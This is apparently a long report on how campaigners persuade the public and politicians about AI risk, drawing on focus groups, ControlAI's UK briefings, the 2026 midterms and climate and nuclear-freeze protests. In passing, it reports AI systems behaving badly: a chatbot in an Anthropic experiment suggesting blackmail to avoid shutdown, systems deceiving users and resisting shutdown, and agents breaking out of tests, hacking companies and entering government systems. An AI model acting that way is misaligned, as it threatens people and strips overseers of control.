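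Creators may also reach people who would never follow an AI safety group. Janet Oganah, one of the fellows, has a TikTok audience that is about 70% women, with followers in Britain, the United States and East Africa. She talks about AI mainly in connection with work. It is plausible that viewers would listen to someone they have followed for years when they would ignore a stranger, but nobody has tested this with warnings about AI.

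Paying for a warning could make it less believable. Opponents already accuse the movement of manufacturing alarm. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of the technology. A viewer who distrusts Altman because of his financial interest could distrust a sponsored video for the same reason. Sponsored presenters may also have doubts about the message. Hank Green, who made the SciShow episode with ControlAI, said he leaned towards thinking it silly that AI would kill us, though he took the other views seriously. Admitting this may make Green more believable to viewers who share his doubts, even if a sponsor would have preferred more conviction.

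### The order of the argument

Engagious recommends a script in four steps, which it found worked with men and women on both sides:

1. Current problems: jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and loss of privacy.
2. Emerging problems: the Hugging Face incident.
3. Future problems: people using AI to cause a catastrophe or to control others, and then AI itself as a threat.
4. Specific remedies: government tests of AI systems, compulsory incident reports, a "kill switch", stronger controls on chip exports, freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does not, and more say for citizens over data centres.

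This approach starts with claims that listeners already accept, then uses the trust this earns to introduce less familiar ones. The third step introduces people who misuse AI before AI that acts on its own. This order fits the Quinnipiac University Poll's finding that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity.

Before the first round, Engagious expected that starting with current problems would make catastrophic risks more credible, but it did not foresee the need for a real example. If the first script followed the same plan, the order alone was not enough to convince conservatives. Engagious reports no group that heard about the catastrophe first, so the tests cannot show that this order works better than the reverse. Jobs and children do well in comparisons of frames, so they are a sensible opening. But focus group participants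 stay until the end, while someone watching on a phone may leave before the third step and remember the video as being about jobs.

The last step, the call for regulation, needs care too. Conservatives grudgingly accepted regulation, but they preferred specific measures to "more regulation", which made them think of bureaucracy. Liberals liked the measures but doubted that anyone would enforce them properly. One woman asked who was regulating the regulators. Some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement.

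In the first round, participants supported all six remedies whether or not they worried about future catastrophes, so a campaign for only those remedies may not need to make catastrophe believable. A campaign to halt the development of superintelligence does need to, because problems with jobs or data centres would hardly justify such a drastic step.

### Science fiction, jargon and numbers

The second Engagious script admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction and Hollywood. Participants responded by naming films and series, including *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and *Star Trek*. Engagious thinks the admission gave them a familiar point of reference. This is encouraging for campaigners who fear that such comparisons will make the danger look fictional, but the groups heard about a real incident along with the admission, which may be why the films seemed relevant rather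 than ridiculous. Few of the people who rejected the extinction statement in 2023 objected, unprompted, that the danger sounded like science fiction.

Technical terms are easier to do without. Jeffrey Ladish, founder of the research group Palisade Research, told the creators in Berkeley that terms like "recursive self-improvement" (AI that makes itself more capable) mean nothing to most people. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer, Ladish learned to tell strangers in bars and airports "I think we might all die", and found that they wanted to hear more, though they may not have believed it. Unfamiliar terms also lowered concern in a study from another field, published in *npj Biodiversity* in October 2026.

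A stronger word can attract far more attention to a warning without making it more convincing. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched it until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's paper. The video then got 10 million views. Some of those viewers may have felt cheated when they found that nobody had died, and may trust the next warning less.

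Numbers can also backfire. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, an argument from expert opinion lowered people's estimates of the risk. Readers of the study noticed that this was probably because the text gave 5% as an example of the chance that experts put on human extinction. The median American in Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey had already said 15%, and to someone with that estimate, 5% is reassuring. A campaigner who finds 5% terrifying could compare it with a risk that people refuse to take, such as boarding a plane with a one-in-twenty chance of crashing.

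Readers also noted that adding counterarguments reversed the arguments' effect. One suggested following each counterargument with a reply. That would be a more realistic test, since anyone who hears a warning about AI will eventually hear someone dispute it.

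## How politicians and officials are persuaded

A member of parliament who believes a warning about AI has to decide whether to act on it, whereas a voter can simply go on worrying. She needs a remedy that would work and that she could help bring about. If her party's leaders are seeking investment from AI companies, she could lose a promotion by attacking those companies in a speech. She may also doubt that the speech would win her any votes, since her constituents mostly write to her about buses and hospital waiting times.

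Politicians also have little time to study the subject. British parliamentarians often have only two to five staff to cover every issue, so they may welcome anyone who can explain a technical subject in half an hour, whether from a campaign or an AI company.

### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI began briefing British parliamentarians in late 2024, with no contacts in Parliament and about three staff on the task. Staff write to a politician they don't know to ask for a meeting, where they explain the risk and ask the politician to sign a statement. They then encourage signatories to speak publicly, and help them with debates, amendments and bills.

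A ControlAI adviser who has given more than 140 of these briefings describes them in *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat*. Parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users or resists being shut down, no engineer programmed it to, and that experts don't know how to prevent this behaviour. One interrupted to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" The adviser now brings up practical steps much earlier. Voters in focus groups also preferred specific remedies, but a politician has more reason to ask for one because she may have to defend it.

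The adviser found, unexpectedly, that politicians' backgrounds affected their reactions more than whether they were Labour or Conservative. One politician might have studied computer science or worked on environmental problems that require international cooperation, and another might have a child in the technology industry. The adviser warns against changing the message to suit a party, because politicians tell each other what they have heard.

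The statement reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company chiefs have said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It contrasts useful specialised AI with superintelligence, which "would compromise national and global security", and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. More than 100 parliamentarians had signed it by February 2026, although several MPs and staffers who saw an early version had predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

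They were wrong about the word, but the way the statement uses it may have helped. The first sentence attributes the warning to other people, so a politician can sign without believing that AI could cause extinction. Signatories endorse only the claim about security and the call for regulation.

lgonza (2026), in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, reports that 125 parliamentarians had signed by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, divided almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in devolved legislatures such as the Scottish Parliament. That makes about 46 MPs, or 7% of the Commons. lgonza belongs to Torchbearer Community, a group that ControlAI staff helped to found, and used ControlAI's own figures.

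According to those figures, 48.5% of politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. Even if all 160 meetings had been with such politicians, they would have produced only about 78 signatures, so dozens of the 125 signatories probably signed by email or before their meeting began. The rate covers only politicians who agreed to meet, who were presumably more open to the subject than those who ignored the invitation.

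lgonza ranks the campaign among the fastest in recent British politics, but this depends on whom one counts. ControlAI won over about 46 MPs in 16 months, or 35 a year. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a law on climate and nature, signed up 192 MPs in five and a half years, which is also 35 a year. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on leaving the European Union, got 87 in about 12 months. ControlAI comes out ahead only with the help of peers and members of devolved legislatures. It did have a harder subject, though, since almost every MP already had a view on Europe or the climate, and few had heard of superintelligence.

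### What the endorsements led to

Signatures matter if the signatories go on to act. Two debates in the House of Lords followed the campaign, and in March 2026 a supporter, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, tabled an amendment to a government cyber security bill. The amendment would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. lgonza reports that ControlAI helped draft it and that 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored it.

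In September, Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that ControlAI drafted it. The bill would create criminal offences, restrict work that leads towards superintelligence, and require the government to seek a global ban. The law firm notes that bills from individual MPs very rarely become law, because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack government support.

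More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support of the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). This is fewer than the 93 at Westminster who had signed the milder statement by May. Some of those 93 may have wanted regulation but not a ban, and others may not have replied in time.

The government declined to support the bill. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told an audience at Labour's conference that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacks the necessary data centres and its copyright law makes training a frontier language model illegal. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". A technology lawyer whom Breese quotes said that this overstated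 the law, because developers who copy unlicensed material risk a lawsuit but are not forbidden to train a model.

Sobel's bill was due for its next stage on 13 November. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, describes a debate planned for 19 November as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber, so the bill was probably not debated on 13 November. Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP who supports ControlAI's campaign, was to lead the later debate and call for binding rules and international cooperation.

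ControlAI has put AI risk on Parliament's agenda but has not secured a law, partly because ministers control most of the Commons' time and AI companies concentrate on ministers. lgonza counts at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with the industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. ControlAI says it has also briefed the prime minister's office, and its *Campaign Statement* page mentions a full draft bill that it presented there.

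Even the attention that AI now gets in Westminster may owe more to events than to briefings. In July, Ahmed's *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (2026) reported that the new prime minister had given the AI minister a seat at cabinet meetings. Luciana Berger, a peer who leads the campaign with ControlAI, welcomed this but did not claim credit for it. Narayan's statement to Parliament on 7 September, *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), responded to the summer's incidents, in which AI agents did things their operators had not intended. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) also cites agents that broke out of tests and got into government systems. It lists gaps in Britain's safeguards, including the lack of compulsory incident reports and of a power to stop dangerous systems. Such a power resembles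 Sobel's amendment.

Briefings may have prepared some politicians to take those incidents seriously. ControlAI could have tested this by approaching a random half of MPs first, then comparing how often each half raised the subject before it approached the second half.

### What officials think about AI

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected members of American county, city and township governments in 2022, before ChatGPT's release that November, and 504 in 2023. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%, with increases from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The researchers acknowledge that ChatGPT may not have been the only cause.

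Republican and Democratic officials mostly expected the same harms from AI but disagreed about what to do. Expecting a harm also did not commit them to a particular remedy. Almost half (48%) thought AI would reduce jobs in their area, but only 24% thought a universal basic income would be good for the country, while 76% favoured retraining. About half (52%) felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, so many might have welcomed a briefing. But these officials had little say over frontier AI, and their answers are more than three years old.

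Teneo's *Persuasion with Precision* (2026) includes a poll from the first quarter of 2026 that asked 102 British MPs to pick the argument against wider use of AI that would be most persuasive to MPs.

| Argument | Share of MPs |
|---|---|
| Fraud and abuse | 31% |
| Unpredictable, possibly irreversible harm | 29% |
| Loss of middle-income jobs | 17% |
| Damage to creative industries | 10% |
| Use of electricity and other resources | 8% |
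| Surveillance and bias | 5% |

In Social Change Lab's trial, environmental harm was the best subject for getting the British public to act, but hardly any MPs chose it. The argument about unpredictable harm, which came second, is the closest on the list to a warning about loss of control, though it is about technology developing faster than regulation and does not mention extinction. Labour MPs were more likely than Conservatives to choose jobs (20% against 5%), but the poll included only 21 Conservatives, so 5% is one MP.

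Teneo, a consultancy that helps companies make their case, asked these MPs what would sway other MPs. Their answers don't show what they believe themselves, and they may be wrong about their colleagues. In the same report, Teneo randomly assigned members of the public to read one of five arguments for AI or none. The argument that AI can be developed safely scored well for being believable and relevant, but support for AI among its readers was 45%, the same as among people who read no argument. An argument about better public services raised support to 56%.

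Experiments on legislators are rarer. In *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislators, varying the content at random. Emails that told a story drew about as much engagement as emails that gave expert information, and both drew more than a neutral email. This suggests that campaigners need not choose between the two when they ask for a meeting. But the experiment measured responses such as clicking on a link, which takes far less commitment than voting for a bill, and it did not test warnings of extinction.

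### When public opinion changes policy

Campaigners who cannot get enough meetings with ministers often hope that voters will pressure ministers instead. The best-known evidence against this hope comes from *Testing Theories of American Politics*, by the political scientists Gilens and Page (2014). They took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a change in national policy, and checked whether the government made the change within four years. They then compared three possible influences: the views of people on middle incomes, the views of people near the top of the income scale, and the positions of powerful interest groups.

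Gilens and Page found that the views of middle-income people, taken alone, predicted policy fairly well. That relationship almost disappeared once they accounted for the views of the affluent and the positions of interest groups. With each influence measured from 0 to 1, the estimated effect was 0.03 for middle-income people, 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. Policy was hard to change in any case. Even when 80% of the public favoured a change, the government made it only about 43% of the time.

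The main criticism is that the rich and the middle class usually want the same thing, which makes their influence hard to separate. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90% of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. The middle class may therefore lack influence of its own but still get much of what it wants. The finding about interest groups is more worrying for AI campaigners, because the industry can outspend them and most Americans already support regulation.

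Voters may have more influence on issues they pay attention to. Culpepper argues this in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), a study of the rules on corporate takeovers. When few voters are watching, politicians rely on companies for expertise and lose nothing by siding with them, but they can lose their seats for doing so once many voters are watching.

Experimental evidence suggests that legislators respond when they learn what their voters want. In 2008, Butler and Nickerson surveyed New Mexico residents about a tax rebate and sent a randomly chosen half of the state's representatives the results for their own districts. Those who received the results were more likely to vote as their constituents wished. A campaign on AI risk could likewise poll a legislator's own district and send her the results, which may influence her more than a national poll.

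But public attention doesn't guarantee that a popular policy will pass. Large majorities of Americans have long supported background checks on all gun sales, and mass shootings regularly put the subject on front pages, yet Congress has not required them. The issues Gilens and Page studied were not all obscure either, since pollsters had thought each one worth asking about.

### AI in the 2026 midterms

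The US elections of November 2026 were the first national test of whether voters would punish or reward politicians over AI. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Some candidates campaigned on AI, but the issue didn't necessarily decide their races.

Voters can call AI a major factor in their vote without making it the main one, so polls that seem to conflict can both be right. *It was a data center election after all* (Reason, 2026) reported that a majority of voters had told exit pollsters that data centres were a top issue for them. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) gives the figure in NBC's exit poll as 56% for AI and data centres together. But Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, found that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). His respondents still put AI companies among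 the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on.

AI clearly mattered where people voted directly on data centres. The side opposing development won 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, losing only in Harwood, North Dakota. Almost half of the measures were in Ohio. Measures tend to reach the ballot in places where opponents have already organised, so these results overstate hostility elsewhere. But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that big majorities of voters opposed building data centres in their own communities.

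AI's effect on races between candidates is much harder to judge. Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had included hard-line stances on data centres in their platforms, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews won a Senate seat from an opponent she called "Data Center Darline", even though Leading the Future, the industry's campaign network, supported that opponent with millions of dollars. AI may have helped all four, but Democrats also won in other places where the party usually loses, so these four might have won on the issue of prices alone.

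The record of Public First, a network funded largely by Anthropic that supports AI safety rules, supports the same conclusion. It backed candidates from both parties. Gage reports that its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost, as one would expect if party mattered far more than AI. Two other groups targeted a total of ten candidates as too close to the AI industry. All ten lost, but most were Republicans in a very bad year for their party. Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave.

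Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that AI decided some local races and ballot measures but not the election. Hashim nevertheless thinks the result has made strong federal legislation much more likely, because Democrats have repeatedly called AI a priority and now need fewer Republican votes. Hashim expects a bill with compulsory testing and government approval of the most powerful models to pass Congress in early 2027. Any bill would still need President Trump's signature, and Hashim's hope that Trump might sign rests on guesses about how he will react to defeat.

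Hashim also expects members of Congress to be less afraid of the AI industry's money now that candidates the industry backed have lost. Hashim counts one competitive race that Leading the Future entered and Gage counts three, and it lost all of them. A legislator who concludes that siding with AI companies loses votes may support stricter rules, even if those candidates lost because of grocery prices.

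## What climate and anti-nuclear campaigns show about public pressure

Elections come only every few years, and few people voted on AI even in 2026. Campaigners who want to pressure governments between elections often look to the climate protests that began in 2018 and the American campaign of the early 1980s to freeze the nuclear arms race. Researchers have used experiments to measure climate protest's effects on opinion fairly well, but historians still argue about what the freeze campaign achieved.

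### Five conditions for a movement

Social Change Lab, which ran the British trial of AI messages, thinks movements take off when five conditions are in place: a shared grievance, a trigger event, leaders with a compelling story, resources, and a political opening. The lab checked AI against this list in *Where is the AI safety movement?*, published by Waging Nonviolence in June 2025, and concluded that no movement existed yet, though much had changed by December 2026.

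More people now have grievances against AI, but their grievances differ. The lab wrote in 2025 that people were more infatuated with AI than afraid of it. Pew's 2026 survey found far more concern than excitement among Americans. But parents worry about chatbots, workers about layoffs and neighbours about data centres. Even people who march against AI do so for different reasons. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, the invitation to a London march on 5 December, lists misinformation, surveillance, stolen copyright and damage to the environment. It does not mention extinction, the reason PauseAI, a group that wants a halt to advanced AI, had marched to Downing Street two weeks earlier.

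The lab argues that trigger events, such as the Chernobyl disaster and the murder of George Floyd, mostly strengthen movements that already exist. AI has had no disaster on that scale, but September 2026 produced something like a trigger. AI agents that hacked companies were already in the news when an Anthropic researcher put the risk of human extinction within ten years at more than 10%, according to IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026). Within days, tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign, reports Foot (2026) in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*. The group had already been protesting for three years, which fits the lab's argument. Foot gives the deadline for the 10% chance as the end of the decade, about six years sooner, so some readers got a more alarming warning than others.

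AI still has no equivalent of Greta Thunberg. In 2025 the lab observed that the warnings of Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, had quickly dropped out of the news. More public figures now warn of catastrophe, but most of them are scientists, executives or former employees of AI companies, and none speaks for a movement.

Campaigns on AI risk now have more funding. The Climate Emergency Fund supports groups that organise around AI, and Anthropic has financed a network that backs candidates who favour safety rules. But the industry has its own well-funded network, and money for election advertising does not necessarily build local groups.

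The political opening has probably changed the most. Democrats, some of whom campaigned on AI, will control Congress from January 2027. In Britain, Parliament is paying more attention to AI, but ministers have refused to back a ban on superintelligence.

The list is better at explaining past movements than at predicting new ones. The lab illustrates it with movements that grew, so it doesn't show how many others had the same advantages and failed to grow. Nor does it specify how much grievance or money is enough. It also covers whether a movement will grow, not whether it will win, and some of the lab's examples of successful resistance to AI were small. Google's staff protested against Project Maven, which used AI to assist drone warfare, and the company withdrew. Google needed their work, which gave them an advantage that outside protesters lack.

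### Extinction Rebellion in 2019

In April 2019 Extinction Rebellion (XR), a British group that uses peaceful civil disobedience, blocked five road junctions in central London for ten days. Organisers claimed tens of thousands of participants, and police made more than 1,000 arrests. *Large-Scale Disruptive Activism Strengthened Environmental Attitudes in the United Kingdom* (Kenward and Brick, 2024) combined two studies of the protests' effect on public opinion. For the first, a polling company surveyed 832 British adults around the start of the protests, then resurveyed 540 of them during the protests and 442 in the weeks afterwards.

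The protests made XR famous. The share of people who had heard of it rose from 9% to 48% during the protests and was 50% afterwards. Concern about the environment rose much less. Kenward and Brick express changes as Cohen's d, which divides the change in the average by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary:

d = (average afterwards − average before) / standard deviation

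Between the first and last surveys, concern rose by d = 0.16, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 56th.

Even this small rise may have had other causes. People who learned about XR during the protests did not become more concerned than people who still had not heard of it. School strikes and a David Attenborough documentary were also drawing attention to the climate that year. The rise would also not be statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction. With five opinions measured at two later points, each comparison would need a P value below 0.005, and the lowest for concern was 0.010.

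Other polls show a larger change in salience. The share of Britons who put the environment among the country's three most important issues rose from roughly 17% just before the protests to roughly 27% afterwards. Given the close timing, Kenward and Brick think the protests were the main cause. If they are right, the protests did more to make the environment a priority than to make people worry about it. That would be relevant to AI campaigners, because people also worry about AI without making it a priority.

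The second study was an experiment with 1,441 people, most of whom had heard little or nothing about XR. Each person saw either one of three reports on the first day of the protests or a BBC video about Shakespeare's house in London. The table compares each report with the Shakespeare video.

| Outcome | BBC video | Daily Mail article | XR's own video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the disruption | Small rise | No effect | Medium to large rise |
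| Dissatisfaction with government action | No effect | No effect | Small rise |
| Intention to take part in activism | No effect | Very small fall | Very small rise |
| Support for a citizens' assembly on climate | No effect | Small fall | No effect |
| Environmental concern | No effect | No effect | No effect |

XR's video raised support for the disruption by d = 0.6, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 73rd, but raised the intention to take part by only d = 0.1. People can apparently approve of protesters without wanting to join them. Only the Daily Mail report was written, so its weaker results could be due to the format as well as the newspaper.

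Extinction Rebellion paid for both studies, and Kenward took part in the protests, though Brick did not. Kenward and Brick published their data and planned most of their analysis in advance. Almost half of the people in the first survey had dropped out by the last one, so the results may not hold for the whole population.

The effect on policy is harder to establish. The lab credits XR with getting Parliament to adopt the phrase "climate emergency", but the declaration did not oblige the government to act. In June 2019 Britain wrote a target of net-zero emissions by 2050 into law. The government had asked its advisers about such a target in October 2018, six months before the protests, so XR may have helped the law pass, but it did not start the process. Kenward and Brick conclude that public concern did not obviously translate into better policy.

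XR's popularity probably suffered later in 2019, after an action at Canning Town in east London that mainly affected poor and ethnic-minority Londoners. Its growth slowed afterwards. The group has since promised to disrupt only the government, not the public.

### Newer experiments on disruption

By 2023, road blockades were familiar in Britain, and Just Stop Oil was the best-known disruptive group. Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports preliminary results from a test of real press coverage. The study drew 100 articles at random, favouring those with more readers, from all mainstream news coverage of disruptive environmental protests over two years. It then compared 2,573 people who had each read one of the articles with 649 who had read none.

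| Outcome | Non-readers | Change among readers |
|---|---|---|
| Named the environment as a top problem facing the UK | 13% | +13 points |
| Supported three environmental policies, on average | 47% | +3 points |
| Saw themselves as environmentalists | 54% | −5 points |
| Concern about climate change | not given | No measurable change |
| Intention to act | not given | No measurable change |

Vandeweerdt writes "13%" for the first change, presumably meaning percentage points. A relative increase of 13% would be a rise from 13% to only about 15%, which would be within the margin of error.

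The first result is large, but people had just read about the environment when they answered. The comparison group read nothing, so an article about a heatwave that mentioned no protest might have had the same effect. The 3-point rise in support for policies is small. For groups of this size, a simple difference between shares has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the researchers must have used more than the shares alone to find the rise significant.

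It is also unclear whether the results were good for the protesters overall. Vandeweerdt thinks the increase in policy support matters more than the drop in the number of people who call themselves environmentalists. Some of those who rejected the label may only have meant that they were not like the protesters in the article. Of twelve colleagues asked informally, six leaned towards Vandeweerdt's view, one leaned the other way and five thought it was too uncertain to judge.

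Two 2025 experiments found a similar trade-off, which the researchers call the "climate activist's dilemma". Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes how 178 Australian students and 511 British adults read about either a peaceful rally with placards or activists who blockaded a building and sprayed it with paint. Both samples judged the blockaders more immoral and supported them less. But in the British sample, the more extreme protest raised concern about climate change and the intention to act, and did not reduce support for the wider cause.

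This conflicts with the larger British trial, in which neither concern nor intentions changed. One study compared two kinds of protest, while the other compared protest news with nothing. The larger trial also used real articles, which makes it the better guide to how people react to newspaper coverage. Both studies suggest that disruption damages activists' image more than their cause.

### The radical flank effect

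A movement's most disruptive groups can increase or reduce support for its moderate groups or its cause. This is known as the radical flank effect. A charity with a petition may look more reasonable next to people who glue themselves to a road, and a minister may prefer to deal with the charity. But the public may blame the whole movement for what a few members do.

Kenward and Brick cite a 2022 experiment by Simpson and colleagues in which people who learned about a climate faction with unpopular disruptive tactics became more supportive of the movement's mainstream. The mainstream looked better by comparison. Studies of other causes, including civil rights, have found that such factions can either help or harm the wider movement. Harm is more likely when the faction is violent, or when the cause already seems to be making progress through ordinary politics, because disruption then seems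 unnecessary.

Nobody appears to have tested the effect for AI. It helps only if people know of a moderate group. Many Britons in 2019 had heard of Greenpeace, but few people today are likely to have heard of ControlAI. Someone who learns that activists have blockaded OpenAI's office may know of no other AI safety campaigners and assume they are all like that.

### From sympathy to participation

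Protest wins sympathy more easily than recruits, so campaigners also need ways to bring people in. *Tell, don't ask* (Shreedhar, 2026) describes a Facebook trial in which Extinction Rebellion (XR) tried to fill local meetings. More than 350,000 users near Birmingham, Cardiff and Oxford saw an invitation to register interest in an XR talk. The invitations varied in tone and showed a flood, a protest or a diverse group of participants. Those worded as urgent instructions did better than those worded as polite requests.

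The instruction not to "stand by idly" worked best with the flood picture, and XR's usual pictures of protests did worse. Shreedhar thinks a polite request seems out of place in an emergency, which makes people doubt the message. Cardiff had the weakest response despite its higher flood risk, perhaps because residents did not know about the risk or did not connect it with climate change. AI campaigners have no obvious counterpart to the flood picture, since a photograph of a data centre does not look like an emergency. The trial counted clicks, and nobody knows how many of the people who clicked went to a meeting.

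*A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 short exercises meant to get people to campaign on climate change. Each of the 31,324 American participants did one exercise or watched a video about tying knots. Afterwards they could sign a petition, write to a representative, donate money provided by the researchers or commit to other actions. The researchers converted each response to a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged the results into scores for public, political and financial advocacy.

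The most consistently effective exercise combined collective efficacy, the belief that people can change things by acting together, with the idea that taking part would make participants happier and connect them with others. To support the first idea, participants read about successful campaigns, such as the Sunrise Movement's work on the US climate law of 2022. The exercise raised the public advocacy score by 10 points out of 100 and the political score by 6. Follow-up experiments suggested that both ideas were needed for the full effect. An exercise that paired possible solutions with fear and injustice was less effective.

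Emphasising the side benefits of climate action, such as jobs and better health, had no detectable effect on any kind of advocacy. AI campaigners should therefore be wary of promising that safety rules will also be good for innovation. The finding is not evidence against their messages about job losses, because those describe a harm to prevent rather than a side benefit.

Different exercises worked best for different actions. Calling environmental protection patriotic produced the most letters, raising the share of people who wrote one from 41% to about 47%. An appeal to keep America's nature pure and sacred raised the financial score by 6 points. It also worked on Republicans, although most of the exercises had little effect on them.

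Some of the measures greatly overstated how much people would act. In the control group, the figure for committing to attend climate marches was 65%, far more than the share of Americans who will ever go to one. Two weeks later, Goldwert and colleagues found no difference between any exercise and the control group. But only a quarter of participants, about 450 per condition, answered again, so the follow-up could have missed lasting effects of several points.

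AI campaigners could still borrow the tactic of describing past successes, though they have fewer of them. A campaign could cite California's SB 53, for example, but it would also have to explain what a supporter's letter or phone call could achieve next.

### The nuclear freeze

The nuclear freeze movement started in 1980, when Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst and doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published the roughly four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race". It proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, along with the missiles and aircraft that carry them. In *Freeze AI!*, Lovely (2026) urges AI campaigners to copy the movement and argues that Forsberg kept the proposal simple on purpose. Forsberg thought most people avoided campaigns against single weapons because these involved technical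 arguments and asked only one side to give something up.

Later that year, Randy Kehler and other peace activists put a freeze question on the ballot in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts. It won 59% of the vote in districts that Ronald Reagan also carried. Freeze questions later went before about a third of the American electorate and passed almost everywhere. These results gave the campaign evidence that its support reached beyond people who went to protests.

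The new Reagan administration helped the movement by alarming people. One defence official said everybody would survive a nuclear war if there were "enough shovels" to dig shelters. Retired admirals, trade unions, pacifists and Catholic bishops all supported a freeze. In June 1982 an estimated million people marched to Central Park in New York, then the largest protest in American history. The movement grew without a new nuclear disaster or a leader as famous as Thunberg, which suggests that a campaign does not need to meet all the lab's conditions equally well.

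In November 1983 about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film in which a nuclear war destroys towns in Kansas and Missouri. Surveys around the broadcast found little change in people's views on arms policy, perhaps because most already feared nuclear war. Reagan saw the film before it aired and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". But new American missiles began arriving in West Germany within days of the broadcast.

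The movement did not get its freeze. The House of Representatives passed a weakened, nonbinding resolution in May 1983, and the Senate rejected the idea. In 1984 Reagan won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported a freeze. In 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty to eliminate a whole class of missiles.

Historians disagree about how much credit the movement deserves for that treaty. Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the anti-nuclear movement, argues that public pressure pushed Reagan away from confrontation and towards negotiation. Others point to Gorbachev, who took power in 1985 and made concessions that earlier Soviet leaders had refused, or to Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons. Reagan's admirers credit the military build-up that the movement opposed. These explanations can all be partly true. The movement clearly changed what politicians had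 to talk about, and Reagan's language softened in 1984. But the treaty came five years after the march in Central Park, and it also depended on a Soviet leader whom American protesters had no part in choosing.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Trippenbach and colleagues point out that the audience of *The Day After* already knew what a nuclear weapon could do. Nobody has seen an AI destroy a city, so AI campaigners first have to convince people that the catastrophe is possible. The dial tests of 2026 suggest that real incidents help, but an AI that breaks into a company's computers is much less frightening than a nuclear explosion.

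Voters also had no everyday use for nuclear weapons, so a freeze on missiles would have taken nothing away from the average family. But most British adults use AI, and many people hope it will produce new medicines. A halt to advanced AI would mean giving up or postponing something they may want.

A third difference is that limits on AI would be harder to enforce than limits on nuclear weapons. Two governments owned almost all nuclear weapons, and satellites could count missile silos. Several companies in more than one country build advanced AI, and an inspector cannot tell from outside a data centre what is happening inside. The superpowers also had roughly equal arsenals in 1980, whereas a halt to AI development now would preserve the lead of American companies, which could make it harder for China to accept.

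Forsberg's plan applied to both superpowers, so it addressed the question "What about the Soviets?" This approach carries over well to AI, because campaigners face the same question about China. Some now ask companies for a conditional pause, in which each would stop if the others did, while others want an international treaty. Local votes could also work for AI. Opponents of data centres have already won many of them, but a vote against a data centre does not show that residents want to halt advanced AI. A district vote on a halt would show campaigners and the district's representative much more clearly whether residents want one.

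### AI protests so far

Two people came to PauseAI UK's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. Marches have grown since then, although reports of their size often differ.

| Date | Place | Organisers | Reported attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | London | PauseAI UK | 2 |
| 21 March 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | "Dozens" to about 200 |
| 21 November 2026 | London | PauseAI | "Hundreds" to about 1,000 |
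| 5 December 2026 | London | Extinction Rebellion and Pull The Plug | Hundreds |

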